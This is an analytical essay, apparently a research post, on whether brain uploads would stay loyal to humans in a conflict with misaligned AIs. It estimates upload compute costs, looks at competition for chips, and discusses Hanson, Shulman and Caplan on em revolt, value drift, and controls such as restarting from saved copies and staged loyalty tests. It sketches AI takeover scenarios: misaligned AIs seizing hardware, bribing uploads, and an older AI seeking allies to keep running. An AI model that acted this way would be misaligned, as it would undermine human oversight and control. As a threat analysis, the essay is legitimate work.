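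The example also treats each party as a united bloc, although uploads would probably be divided among rival clans and cities. Suppose one clan holds 3 of the uploads' 4 units and another holds 1. The small clan could form a winning alliance of 6 units either with the AIs or with the large clan and the humans. It would get a sixth of the winnings either way, so a group with one unit out of eleven could decide the conflict. The AIs would keep 83% by allying with it, so they could offer it far more than a sixth and still be better off than if they lost. A superorganism might keep a single clan united, but it wouldn't necessarily unite the clans with one another. AIs and humans could split in the same way.

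Finally, the model determines the winner by adding up each side's weights, but in a war a weaker side can win with a surprise attack. Power can also change hands before any alliance has formed. If the AIs in the example took all the hardware in the uploads' data centres, they would hold 9 units to the humans' 2, and no uploads would be left to join either side.

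## Whether uploads could compete with AIs for hardware

AIs might take the uploads' hardware without force, by paying more rent for it. This possibility underlies the view that uploads would be too costly to count as a party at all. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition makes the fullest case for this view, arguing that an upload would probably arrive after human-level AI, cost far more per hour than the person it came from, and do no work that an AI couldn't do on a tiny fraction of the chips. If so, it hardly matters whose side uploads would take, because there would be very few of them and someone else would be paying for most of them.

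### What one mind costs to run

The memo measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its estimate starts from a detailed brain model in the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, which updates each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. That takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. An H100 performs about 67 trillion operations of the relevant kind per second, so the arithmetic alone would require over 200,000 chips. Fetching every synapse from memory that often would raise the number to between 400,000 and a million.

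Almost all of this work is wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so a program can ignore a synapse until a signal reaches it and then work out how it has changed in the meantime. The memo estimates that this would speed up the whole simulation by 10 to 50 times. But the program still has to keep idle synapses in memory. The memo puts the total memory needed at 1 to 3.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Memory therefore determines how many chips an upload needs, which is 10,000 to 40,000, with a central estimate of 20,000.

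At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, the central estimate of 20,000 chips comes to $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. Those chips could run the upload at up to five times human speed, so an hour of its thinking would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. A senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour, which makes the upload 40 to 200 times as expensive. The same chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier AI (one of the most capable models available), at 8 to 16 chips each. If later models need 100 chips each, the hardware could still run 200 copies.

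These are rough estimates. Their author made them with a lot of help from the AI model Claude, which also produced the appendices containing most of the detailed arithmetic. The author found no published test of this kind of simulation spread over tens of thousands of chips, and one of the biggest unknowns in the estimates is how long the chips would spend passing signals to one another.

If memory really is the limit, retirement would also be less cheap for old ems than Hanson expects, because slowing an upload to a thousandth of normal speed saves almost nothing while its whole mind stays loaded. A thousand retirees could share one set of chips if the operators loaded each in turn and kept the rest in ordinary storage. Each retiree's share would then cost about $350,000 a year. Storing two petabytes at the memo's cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month would add $480,000 a year, whereas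 Scott Alexander's retired em lived on ten cents a year.

At the same storage price, a backup would cost $40,000 a month to keep in the cloud. Owning the drives would be much cheaper, since the memo's hardware prices imply roughly $20,000 to $100,000 per copy. An upload who could afford to run could therefore easily afford several backups.

### How many would fit

The memo bases its estimate of how many uploads the world could run on AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress. The forecast projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. Newer data mostly support this projection. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It also finds that the capacity added each quarter has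 grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate, 15 million at the start of 2026 would become about 38 million a year later and 94 million by the end of 2027.

If each upload needs 20,000 chips, 15 million chips could run 750 uploads and 94 million could run 4,700, provided the chips did nothing else. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if they had shut down all their AIs, they could have run at most 200 uploads.

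Electricity would be a problem too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the chips in Epoch's count need over 10 gigawatts. An upload's share of that would be about 13 megawatts, whereas a living brain uses roughly 20 watts.

H100-equivalents are a poor measure of the hardware available to uploads. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, the unit compares how many low-precision operations each chip can theoretically perform. A new chip with twice an H100's arithmetic capacity and the same memory counts as two H100-equivalents, but it can't hold any more of a brain than one H100 can. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a newer index of how well hardware runs trained AI models, which takes account of memory and the links between chips. By that measure, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity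 grew 2.6-fold. Uploads also need good memory and fast links, so the hardware that suits them may be growing faster than the usual count suggests, though AIs would benefit at least as much.

In the memo's central case, an upload would use only about a quarter of the arithmetic its chips can do, so chips designed for uploads could leave out much of the rest. But memory makes up nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to a headline finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Leaving out everything except memory would therefore save little more than a third of those costs. Larger savings would require cheaper memory that was still fast enough, or a smaller mind.

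### If fifteen chips were enough

Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do the brain's cognitive work. An upload that ran this efficiently would need about 15 chips, each performing 67 trillion operations a second, if memory were not a constraint.

| Assumption | Chips per upload | Cost per hour | Uploads that 15 million chips could run |
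|---|---|---|---|
| All synapses kept | 40,000 | $80,000 | 375 |
| The memo's central case | 20,000 | $40,000 | 750 |
| Most weak synapses removed | 10,000 | $20,000 | 1,500 |
| Carlsmith's figure, ignoring memory | 15 | $30 | 1,000,000 |

At $30 an hour, an upload would cost less than the knowledge worker and about as much as a copy of a frontier AI. The claim that uploads are too costly to matter therefore depends on a number that is uncertain by a factor of more than a thousand.

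Carlsmith's figure is for matching what a brain can do, but an upload has to do it as one particular person. Fifteen H100s hold 1.2 terabytes, which is one bit for every 18 of the brain's 170 trillion synapses, whereas the memo allows about 100 bits per synapse. A program that small couldn't contain even a crude list of the nurse's synapses, so it would have to be a different kind of program that behaved like her.

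Falling chip prices could also make uploads more affordable, even without compression. If the world's stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year for five years, it could run about 73,000 uploads at 20,000 chips each. Uploads would be no more competitive, however, because AIs would run on the same cheap chips. A rich society could still pay to keep uploads running, as it pays for museums and national parks. Their survival would then depend on somebody's willingness to pay, which would leave them in a weak bargaining position in a conflict.

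### What compression might lose

The memo's central case already assumes some compression through pruning, in which operators delete some of the weakest synapses. Deleting the weakest 50 to 90% might cut memory requirements by a factor of two to ten, but nobody has checked what this does to a detailed brain model. Speech and reasoning might well survive, as they often do after brain injuries, but those are the abilities an examiner would find easiest to test. If the nurse's attachment to her daughter depended on many weak connections, pruning could weaken it without anyone noticing.

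Distillation is a more drastic method. Engineers would run the full emulation, record what it did, and train a smaller neural network to reproduce it. If they could record the signals inside each region of the emulated brain, the network would have a huge amount of data to learn from. If they could use only what the upload said and did, training would take far longer. The memo's guess is that engineers could copy the next few seconds of a person's behaviour with fairly modest resources, but it expresses much less confidence that they could copy how her beliefs and attachments would develop over months or years.

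To learn how the nurse changes in ten years, the engineers might have to run her for ten years. At five times human speed, that would take two calendar years and cost about $700 million. Extra chips wouldn't shorten it much, because she has to live through the first year before she can live through the second. According to the memo, it could also be seriously wrong to put a person through a decade of life to produce training data.

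By the standard Zanichelli and colleagues use, the result would be a simulation of the nurse and no longer an emulation. It would have some of the same weaknesses as a chatbot trained on her diary. Suppose the training data covered thousands of ordinary days, and she asked after her daughter on every one. The distilled version would do the same. But nothing in the data would show what the nurse would do if an AI offered her a thousand years of computing time for a password. The network would produce an answer, but nobody could be sure that she would have given the same one.

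Compression therefore weakens the argument from descent. The more an upload is compressed to run on less hardware, the better it can compete with AIs, but the less reason there is to assume that it kept the loyalties of the person it came from.

### Minds that fit the paperwork

In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, a 2017 blog post, Hanson argues that human minds might do well against other software once they run on the same machines. He observes that human brain software has so far been stuck in brains, while artificial hardware has improved very rapidly. Other software has gained on people partly because of this better hardware. Once human minds can use it too, competition will depend on which software is better at which tasks.

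Quality in this sense includes how well software fits the things around it. Engineers have spent decades matching ordinary programs to computers, which gives those programs an advantage. Human minds fit language, firms, law and government, because people built these for other people. An uploaded lawyer would already know how to read a judge's mood, tell when a client was lying, and work out which partner had to approve a letter.

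Hanson listed the usual reasons for expecting human-like software to lose to other software, which could avoid human biases, remember more reliably, communicate more widely and modify itself more easily. He then ran two informal polls of his Twitter followers, and only about a quarter thought human-like minds would lose badly to the kinds of software people already knew. Most of the pessimism came from expecting entirely new kinds to appear. Hanson found this odd, because the usual reasons apply just as well to familiar software, and a new kind would start with nothing built to suit it. He concluded that people had no specific reason to bet against human-like minds, only a general belief that competition brings a lot of change.

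The polls show only what some of his readers believed in 2017. The argument is also dated, because language models learned to handle contracts, office email and government forms from human writing. Without brain emulation, they acquired much of the fit with human institutions that Hanson counted as an advantage of human minds.

His other point, about fit, now works against uploads. AI chips do most of their arithmetic in units specialised for multiplying large grids of numbers. Those units suit neural networks, but according to the memo, brain simulation can't use them. By its figures, an H100 does roughly eight times as many operations a second for an AI as for an upload at the same precision.

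According to the memo, a human mind probably wouldn't be the better software even without this handicap. Evolution had to build the brain from cells and chemicals, and much of the brain does work that has little to do with abstract thought, such as controlling the body. A faithful upload would keep those parts and pay every hour for the hardware to run them.

An employer could remove some of an upload's human traits. A commenter on Hanson's post expected that telephone helpline workers would lose their concern about insults, and that programmers would lose their sexual drives and their wish for personal success, because every unneeded circuit uses scarce processing power. Hanson says human minds will probably change a lot even if their descendants win. Such a descendant might compete successfully with AIs for hardware, but by then there would be little reason to count it on the humans' side.

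Some demand for unaltered humans would probably remain, since people may want a human juror or nurse. But biological humans could do this work for a fraction of what an upload costs, and nursing also requires hands. Uploads would be left with the jobs that only one particular dead person could do. A widow might pay to talk to her husband, and a film studio might pay a great deal for a famous actor, but few uploads would find a customer willing to pay $40,000 an hour.

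### The Alices and the Bobs

*“Evicting” Brain Emulations* (Shulman 2008), part of a blog debate about AI between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes what would happen to ems who lost such a contest. It assumes Hanson's economy, in which wages are barely enough to live on. An em without property rents the computer she runs on, so if she can't pay, her landlord's usual remedy is to stop running her.

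As in the contest between superorganisms and independent lawyers, slightly more productive ems would bid up the rent on hardware until the others couldn't pay. These better workers would come at first from scanning new people, and later from training. Ems on such low wages couldn't afford thousands of hours of study, so an investor would pay for one copy to study and then make many copies of the graduate. Those copies would take the jobs and hardware of ems without the training.

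In Shulman's example, a Google server farm houses millions of copies of Alice, an expert in one programming language. Then a new language replaces it, and copies of another em, Bob, can do the new work more cheaply. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them. Shulman doubts that they would accept this. They would be numerous and capable, and they would easily find allies because nearly every other em would expect to be evicted eventually. He concludes that ems would probably seize the property of investors, including biological humans, unless someone had a reliable way to make them obey.

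Hanson replied the next day in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*. He noted that people with ordinary personalities have lived in poor societies that accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the old, and that most of those societies weren't totalitarian. Landlords who feared a revolt could promise each em a slow retirement in a cheap virtual world, but societies that could prevent revolt without such promises would have lower costs. He suggested several ways to do this. They could fit the hardware with devices that disable it on repossession, introduce replacements gradually so that the losers never all faced eviction at once, train copies of one person in several skills so that the clan could outlast demand for any one skill, or have ems switched off by other copies of the same person.

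Shulman answered that methods strong enough to keep the Alices calm might also let one power take over the world. Hanson thought that repossession and checks on a worker's record were nowhere near enough to make such a takeover possible. Both accept that human investors are safe only if evicted ems don't fight back effectively. Hanson's case for peace is weakest for ems like the Alices, who have no savings to protect.

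The danger from evicted uploads would depend on how many there were. A million Alices at 20,000 chips each would need 20 billion chips, over 1,300 times Epoch's count of 15 million. Even at 15 chips each, they would use all 15 million. If uploads need as many chips as the memo estimates, a few hundred of them couldn't start a revolution, even if they resented eviction as much as the Alices did.

### When AIs make the higher bid

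Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies, so an upload that needed computing capacity would be bidding in the same market.

Suppose an hour of legal work sells for $200, and an AI on 16 chips works at the speed of a human lawyer. The AI's owner can pay up to $12.50 per chip per hour without losing money. An uploaded lawyer running at five times human speed earns $1,000 an hour but needs 20,000 chips, so she can pay at most five cents per chip per hour, far below today's price of $2.

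A higher price for legal work wouldn't save the upload, because it would raise what AIs can bid for chips in proportion to her pay. If the price is *w* per hour and competition drives the rent as high as AIs can pay, each chip costs *w*/16 per hour. The upload earns 5*w* per hour and pays *N* × *w*/16 for her *N* chips, so she can afford them only if *N* is 80 or less, whatever the value of *w*. If she needs 20,000 chips, that is 250 times too many. She could easily afford Carlsmith's 15 chips. The calculation favors her by assuming that the AI is no better or faster than a human lawyer.

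A worker who is worse than others at everything can still gain from trade by doing whatever she is least bad at, but the gain may not cover her upkeep. This risk is greater for an upload than for a biological human because an upload needs chips to stay alive, and the AIs are short of chips. The chips that run one upload could instead run more than a thousand AIs.

A glut of chips would help an upload by lowering the rent on hardware. But Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than supply, which suggests rents will rise instead.

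Governments could reserve hardware for uploads, cap their rent or forbid anyone to switch them off for debt. At current prices, any of these would be a subsidy of hundreds of millions of dollars a year for each upload. A worldwide halt to AI development would also help, because companies would no longer need chips to train new models, though existing AIs would still be bidding for them. The memo treats a halt as the one situation in which uploads might do much for safety. Its guesses are a 10% chance that uploads are useful in principle and a 10% chance of a political situation that allows a halt, which gives 1% for both together.

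### Living on capital

An upload with enough property could pay for her hardware from investment income instead of competing for work. At a 5% return, a fortune of about $7 billion would yield $350 million a year, enough to run one upload for as long as rents stayed near $2 per chip-hour. She could also buy the chips. Epoch AI says AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so 20,000 of them would cost hundreds of millions, plus the cost of a building and a power supply.

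Owning chips protects her from eviction and gives her a stake in the AIs' success. If AIs bid the rent up to $12.50, she would give up $250,000 in rent for every hour she spent awake. She might decide to sleep for eleven months of the year and grow very rich by renting her chips to AIs during that time.

A wage-earning upload in the same city would want the government to restrain the AIs' bids because they would price her out of her hardware, while the owner profits from them. Although both are uploads, they would probably take opposite sides in a dispute over taxing AI companies, each siding with the biological humans whose finances resembled her own.

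At these prices, most early uploads would be very rich or chosen by a very rich sponsor. If only a few hundred existed, their politics might be better evidence about billionaires than about uploading. An uploaded founder with shares in AI companies might remember his childhood perfectly and still see any shutdown of AIs mainly as a threat to his income.

An upload who owned his own hardware would also have to keep replacing it. AI chips last several years, though experts disagree about how many, and he would have to buy new ones at prices that AIs had helped to bid up, perhaps from factories that AIs ran. Shulman argued in 2008 that the power to fight often depends more on numbers, ability and weapons than on legal title. If the AIs stopped honouring his title, a few hundred uploads could do little to enforce it.

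### Shared trouble and a shared landlord

Losing work to AIs would give uploads and biological humans a common interest. An uploaded accountant and her biological former colleagues would have lost the same jobs to the same AIs. They would all want a share of what the AIs produced, and laws to stop the AIs' owners from keeping everything. An upload who shared none of the AIs' prosperity would also have less reason to protect AIs in a conflict, even though both run on the same chips.

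Uploads and biological humans might disagree over how to divide the money. Running one upload for a year would cost $350 million, which could instead pay 10,000 people $35,000 each. Unemployed humans might reasonably object to spending it on the upload. If an upload needed only 15 chips, it would cost about $260,000 a year to run, and the disagreement would be much milder.

Newer AIs might displace older AIs as well as people. An older model would lose its hardware when a newer one did the same work more cheaply. If it wanted to keep running, it would be in the same position as the Alices, and it might look for allies among uploads. Being displaced by the same newer AIs could therefore lead uploads to side with some AIs against others.

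Uploads' dependence on hardware gives them a stronger reason to side with the AIs, if AIs run that hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Uploads would most likely rent their hardware from one of these companies. If AIs managed the company's data centres, they would set the uploads' rent, schedule repairs and decide whose chips to switch off first in a power shortage.

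Being unable to pay would make this dependence worse. An upload who pays for her hardware can complain, and another host might want her business, but one who runs on charity has to keep her sponsor happy. If the sponsor is a misaligned AI that lets her run for free because she is useful, she may do as it asks despite strong feelings about her unemployed friends. If the sponsor is a human government, her dependence and her resentment at having lost her job both push her towards humans.

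Moving would be hard even if someone offered her hardware elsewhere. Her two petabytes would take almost two days to transfer at 100 gigabits a second, and the AIs running the building would probably notice. An AI that fits on 16 chips could leave over the same connection in under two minutes. A government would need 20,000 free chips somewhere safe, preferably with a recent copy of her already on them, before it asked an upload to risk helping it against her landlord.

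## Whether speed and copying would wear loyalty away

An upload might stop caring about humans if she lived for several centuries before anyone asked for her help, even if she had safe hardware and a daughter she loved. How soon that could happen in calendar time depends on her speed-up, the number of years she experiences per calendar year. Robin Hanson's speed-up figure for a typical emulation is 200 times the 2026 memo's upper limit for early uploads.

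### Five times or a thousand

In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson starts by comparing the speeds of neurons and electronics. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, which is one million to 300 million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. If a program could work out a neuron's firing in 10,000 switching cycles, an em could run a million times faster than a human.

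Most ems would run far below that limit because they have to work with one another. According to the book's website, ems at 1,000 times human speed can meet comfortably only within 15 kilometres of each other. At that speed a human reaction time of a tenth of a second shrinks to a tenth of a millisecond, just long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. Much slower ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended. Hanson expects most ems to run within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. In the chapter *Variations* he adds that the first ems would run near human speed, and that typical speeds might later fall as cities grew and signals took longer to cross them.

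The 2026 memo's limit of about five times human speed assumes an upload running on 20,000 ordinary AI chips. The program simulates the brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and every chip must finish a step and exchange signals with the others before any of them can start the next. The chips have 100 microseconds for each step at human speed and 20 at five times human speed. Each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs roughly 11 microseconds to update them, which leaves about nine of the 20 for communication and everything else. At ten times human speed, the chips would have only 10 microseconds for each step, so they couldn't finish the update.

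Adding chips would shorten the update but make the upload more expensive, and signals would still have to cross the building. At 100 times human speed, the whole step would have to fit into one microsecond, about the time a message and its reply take on the network. At 1,000 times human speed, light would travel only 30 metres during a step.

Specialised hardware could raise this limit, and Hanson assumes ems would have it. But his signal calculation also assumes brain-sized hardware. In a hall 150 metres long, about 1,000 times the length of a brain, signal delays alone would cut his range to between 1,000 and 300,000 times human speed. Typical ems would therefore probably need machines much more compact than today's data centres.

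The two estimates are compatible because the memo describes early uploads and Hanson describes a mature industry. Five looks like the better guess for uploads who arrive while humans and AIs are still struggling for control, unless AIs design brain-sized hardware very quickly.

### Caplan's 40%

Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that the ems' speed undermines Hanson's hope that they would leave human property alone. He calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%, because ems would experience millennia in that time.

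If every generation carries the same 0.5% risk, humans have a 0.995ⁿ chance of keeping their property through *n* generations. Caplan's answer implies about 100 generations a year, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is 39%. With 30-year generations, that requires a speed-up of 3,000, which is within Hanson's range but three times his typical figure. The table applies the same risk per generation to other speeds and shows how long an upload would wait between weekly phone calls to her daughter.

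| Speed-up | Time the upload experiences between weekly calls | 30-year generations per calendar year | Chance of expropriation per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 0.03 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 5 weeks | 0.17 | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 19 years | 33 | 15% |
| 3,000 | 57 years | 100 | 39% |

The risk also depends on how long a generation lasts. If each lasts a subjective century, about as long as the em career Hanson described to MIT IDE, a thousandfold speed-up fits only ten generations into a calendar year, and the risk falls to 5%. At five times human speed and with 30-year generations, the risk would take about 600 calendar years to reach Caplan's figure.

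Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". Caplan responded on Econlib, telling Hanson to set guarantees aside and asking whether the calculation was wrong and, if so, why.

### Would the risk really compound?

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the risk stays constant and arises anew with each generation. Caplan offered 0.5% as an illustration, and nobody has the data to estimate the real number.

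Caplan's 39% risk of expropriation over 100 generations treats each generation's 0.5% risk as independent, but a generation of ems would inherit courts, habits and treaties from the one before. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that em politics is unstable, with a 5% risk of expropriation in every generation, and a 90% chance that it is stable, with no risk. The average risk for the first generation is still 0.5%, but the total over 100 generations is about 10%, because humans stay safe in the stable case. If humans kept their property through the first twenty generations, that would also be evidence that em politics was stable.

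The risk could also rise or fall over time. Ems would gain less from robbing humans as humans' share of wealth shrank, but the ems' personal ties to humans would also be weakening. It is hard to know which change would matter more.

Generations also work differently for ems. A human child has none of her grandmother's memories, but an employer can wake an archived em after centuries of em time and offer her a job. The hundredth generation of workers could therefore include people who remember a human childhood and marriage to a biological human.

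Caplan is still right that a small risk that never goes away adds up to a large one, and that faster ems would reach that point sooner in human time. His calculation gives humans a good reason to prefer slow ems, even though the 40% isn't a forecast.

### Nineteen years between phone calls

The uploaded nurse could try to stay close to her daughter by phoning every Sunday. At a thousandfold speed-up, she would live 19 years between calls. She would have to slow down to talk, and during a ten-minute conversation her colleagues would do almost a week of work. At five times human speed, she would wait five weeks between calls and miss 50 minutes of work.

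Nobody has lived past 122, so we have no evidence of what a 400-year-old would still care about. If minds become as inflexible with age as Hanson expects, a very old em might be unlikely to change her values. Most change in ems' values would then come from replacing old ems with new ones.

Speed would separate the most powerful ems from humans more than it would other ems. In *The Age of Em*, faster ems tend to be bosses, embody more wealth and host meetings. They look down on slowness, partly because humans and retirees are slow. A boss running at 8,000 times human speed would experience 153 years between Sunday calls to a human, and her friends might find it embarrassing that she still made them.

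An emulated mother could keep one copy at human speed to look after her family while a faster copy ran the company. The slow copy would probably go on loving her daughter. But the fast copy's feelings would matter more in a conflict, because she would have access to the company's systems.

### Which copies get copied

A population of uploads could lose its loyalty to humans without any upload changing her mind. Suppose half of them spend a little time each week with human relatives and the other half don't, so employers make 1% more copies of the second group in each round of copying. After 500 rounds, the second group outnumbers the first by about 145 to one. At one round a month this takes about 42 years, but at one round a day it takes less than a year and a half.

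Hanson expects this kind of selection to be strong, with most wages going to the 1,000 most productive clans. Some of the traits he expects it to favour seem good for humans. His chapter summaries describe successful ems as conscientious and agreeable, and because most would be subjectively 50 or older, they would have stronger attachments and commit less crime. But people mostly form attachments to those they live and work with, and most ems would live and work with other ems.

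Poverty might also narrow uploads' concern for others. Hanson cites research on differences between nations suggesting that growing wealth makes people more individualistic, egalitarian and universalist. Universalism would lead an upload to protect humans she had never met. If uploads earned barely enough to stay running, Hanson would expect them to value honour, hierarchy and hard work more, as poor farmers have tended to. The few very rich uploads who could afford today's chip prices would not face this pressure.

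Caplan expects selection to go much further and produce ems who are almost robots. Hanson thinks such extremes are implausible. He points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that their lives make sense to people now. This reasonably answers the claim that ems would stop being recognisably human, but it is less useful on the question of loyalty, because those workers went home to their families at night, while an em might never meet a biological human.

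Selection might also strengthen some loyalties. Shulman (2010) argued in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* that it would favour superorganisms. If so, an upload could become more devoted to her clan and care less about everyone else.

### What editing would take away

Editing could change an upload's values in an afternoon. Salamon observed that people, like evolution, can try variations on the brain, and that they can copy a version that works onto all the available hardware almost at once. She also cited Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, which imagines people engineering job skills separately from the parts of a mind that normally accompany them. Employers might pay more for uploads edited this way, such as a nurse who never stops to worry about her daughter.

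Hanson thinks the complexity of the brain would limit this. He doubts that ems would completely lose any major human capacity, but thinks it more likely that some inclinations, such as those for art, sex or parenting, would weaken. He also expects the most deeply entrenched features to last longest, including those that humans share with most mammals. Care for one's young is one of these, so by his reasoning parental love should be very hard to remove but fairly easy to weaken. A mother who felt half as much love might still phone her daughter every week but refuse to risk deletion for her.

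A speed limit protects an upload against gradual drift but doesn't stop anyone from editing her. Preventing that requires some control over who can write to her files.

### Starting again from a saved copy

Uploads have one defence against value drift that biological people lack. Hanson's summaries suggest that ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. If an upload began to care less about humans, somebody could delete her and restart an earlier copy. Salamon casually described this as "reboot from disk" and added that "Big Brother" could use it to keep people's goals fixed.

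Restarting uploads from saved copies preserves whatever loyalties the owner of the copies wants to preserve. A government could restart anyone who had grown sympathetic to the AIs or critical of the government. An upload might control her own restarts and promise to restart every fifty subjective years, but when the time came she might no longer want to. It might be safer to require both her consent and a court's.

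A person restarted from an old copy is also out of date. Suppose the nurse's saved copy remembers her child as an eight-year-old, and the operators are still restarting it twenty years later. Each time she wakes, she asks for her eight-year-old, but the child is now 28 and has already had to explain this to her several times.

A better way to use saved copies might be to keep one lasting version of the nurse at human speed, talking to her daughter and reading the news. Each morning the operators would copy her, run the copies fast on that day's work, and end them when it was done. Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs". At a thousandfold speed-up, a spur would finish a twelve-hour working day in 43 seconds of ordinary time. Every spur would begin as a woman who had spoken to her daughter that week, and none would live long enough to drift very far. What a spur learned would be lost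 when it ended, although the lasting version could read its reports.

Saved copies could also judge what their successors had done. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed environment that lets out only a single yes or no. Operators could wake a copy of the nurse from before her first job as an upload, show her everything her successor had done, and let her report only whether she approved. At a thousandfold speed-up, she could spend a subjective month reading the record in about 44 minutes. Her disapproval would be a useful warning, although an older self sometimes has good reasons to disagree with a younger one. Her answer would be unreliable if someone had falsified the record.

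Staged tests could encourage loyalty between restarts. Hanson expects ems to agree to spend some time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. He thinks this would make them especially reliable in unusual situations, since any of these might be a test. An upload offered a bribe by a misaligned AI might refuse it in case the offer was a test. This effect would disappear if the AI could prove that the offer was real.

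### One upload, one vote

Copying causes a separate problem for democracy. If each copy had a vote, a clan could win elections by making more copies. Uploads who knew they could outvote humans would have less need of human goodwill.

The essay *3. Uploading* proposes allocating votes and human rights by original biological person. If scanning destroyed a person's brain, her upload would inherit her vote and human rights, and any copies would have to share them. If she survived the scan, she would share them with her uploads. The copies or the government would still need rules for dividing the vote, but nobody would gain power by copying herself.

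In his summaries, Hanson also concludes that "one em one vote" works badly, but he suggests weighting votes by speed. In his economy, the hardware that runs one em at 1,000 times human speed could run a million ems at a thousandth of human speed, so a clan could win elections by slowing down and making more copies. Under speed-weighted voting, the one fast em and the million slow ems would have the same number of votes. Officials would have to monitor everyone intrusively to check how fast they were running.

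Suppose there are 8 billion biological humans and 1,000 scanned people, each with 10 million copies running at 1,000 times human speed.

| Voting rule | Votes for humans | Votes for uploads |
|---|---|---|
| One per upload | 8 billion | 10 billion |
| Weighted by speed | 8 billion | 10 trillion |
| One per original person | 8 billion | 1,000 |

Speed-weighted voting stops clans from cheating one another, but it gives political power to whoever can pay for hardware. Under this system, humans would lose their majority once there were more than 8 million ems running at 1,000 times human speed. Allowing one vote per original person protects humans completely, but 10 million copies of the same person would have to share a vote, even after living apart for so long that they disagreed about nearly everything.

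That could make them dangerous. In the comments on *3. Uploading*, its author argues that a high-tech society has to be egalitarian because it can't risk having even a few very disaffected people with the skill to cause massive damage. By that reasoning, 10 million skilled uploads with almost no political voice would be a serious threat. A reader replied that troublemakers among uploads could probably just be switched off or copied less often. That may be true, but an upload would have little reason to defend people who she knew had made her vote count for almost nothing and might switch her off for complaining.

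Limiting the number of lasting copies would ease the conflict. If each scanned person could have at most ten, each copy would have a tenth of a vote, and temporary copies ("spurs") that ended the same day wouldn't need a vote. The essay also suggests making uploads accept conditions in return for powers that humans lack, such as running faster, copying themselves or improving their minds. They might have to give up mental privacy, let someone modify them to be better aligned, or live under close supervision by an aligned AI.

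Hanson warns that a strong limit on copying would need global coordination and surveillance, which would be hard to manage. Enforcement would be much easier if each upload needed 20,000 chips, because inspectors could look for buildings that used enough electricity to run one. If an upload needed only 15, people could hide copies almost anywhere.

### How fast is too fast

Many parents remain devoted to their children for fifty years, but there is little human evidence about attachments that last longer. If people trusted an upload's loyalty for fifty subjective years after her scan, she could run for ten calendar years at five times human speed. In a two-year conflict, she could run at up to 25 times human speed. At a thousand times human speed, the fifty years would pass in 18 days.

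Lasting loyalty therefore seems plausible for uploads who stay below about 25 times human speed, have few lasting copies and can refuse changes to their minds. They could use spurs for faster work. One vote per original person would suit them fairly well, since only a few copies would share each vote. These uploads would be about as loyal as the people they came from, so they could still be quite selfish and open to bribery.

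If lasting copies ran at 1,000 times human speed and could multiply freely, humans would be unwise to rely on their affection for more than a few weeks, and would have to depend on property law and the uploads' interest in preserving it. Limits on speed and copying would be hardest to maintain during a war with misaligned AIs, because uploads facing much faster opponents would have a strong reason to ask for more speed and copies.

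## How biological humans would treat uploads

An upload who runs slowly and has few copies might stay as loyal as the woman she came from, but people could still drive her away by treating her badly. Suppose the uploaded nurse wakes up with her old name, her savings and a hardware contract that a court will enforce. She could lose all three if misaligned AIs overthrew the government. But if she wakes up as the property of a company that can rent her out, edit her or erase her, a human victory would leave her in human ownership. The AIs in her data centre would belong to the same company on the same terms, and one of them could truthfully point this out to her.

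Uploads and AIs would both need electricity and chips under any government. Whether they also shared a grievance against humans would depend on how humans treated them, so humans could avoid creating one. If humans did create one, uploads could side with an enemy even if it was no kinder to them. In 1775 Lord Dunmore, the royal governor of Virginia, offered freedom to people enslaved by rebels if they would fight for the Crown. Hundreds joined him, even though he owned slaves himself and didn't free them.

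### Why Caplan expects slavery

Bryan Caplan thinks people would treat ems as property. In a 2016 dispute with Hanson, he wrote that a large majority of ems would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argues that people feel little sympathy for anything that isn't human, so neither they nor their courts would do much to protect ems. Humans would at first decide whose brains to copy and where the copies woke up, and with no law or moral feeling to stop them, they would choose whatever was most profitable.

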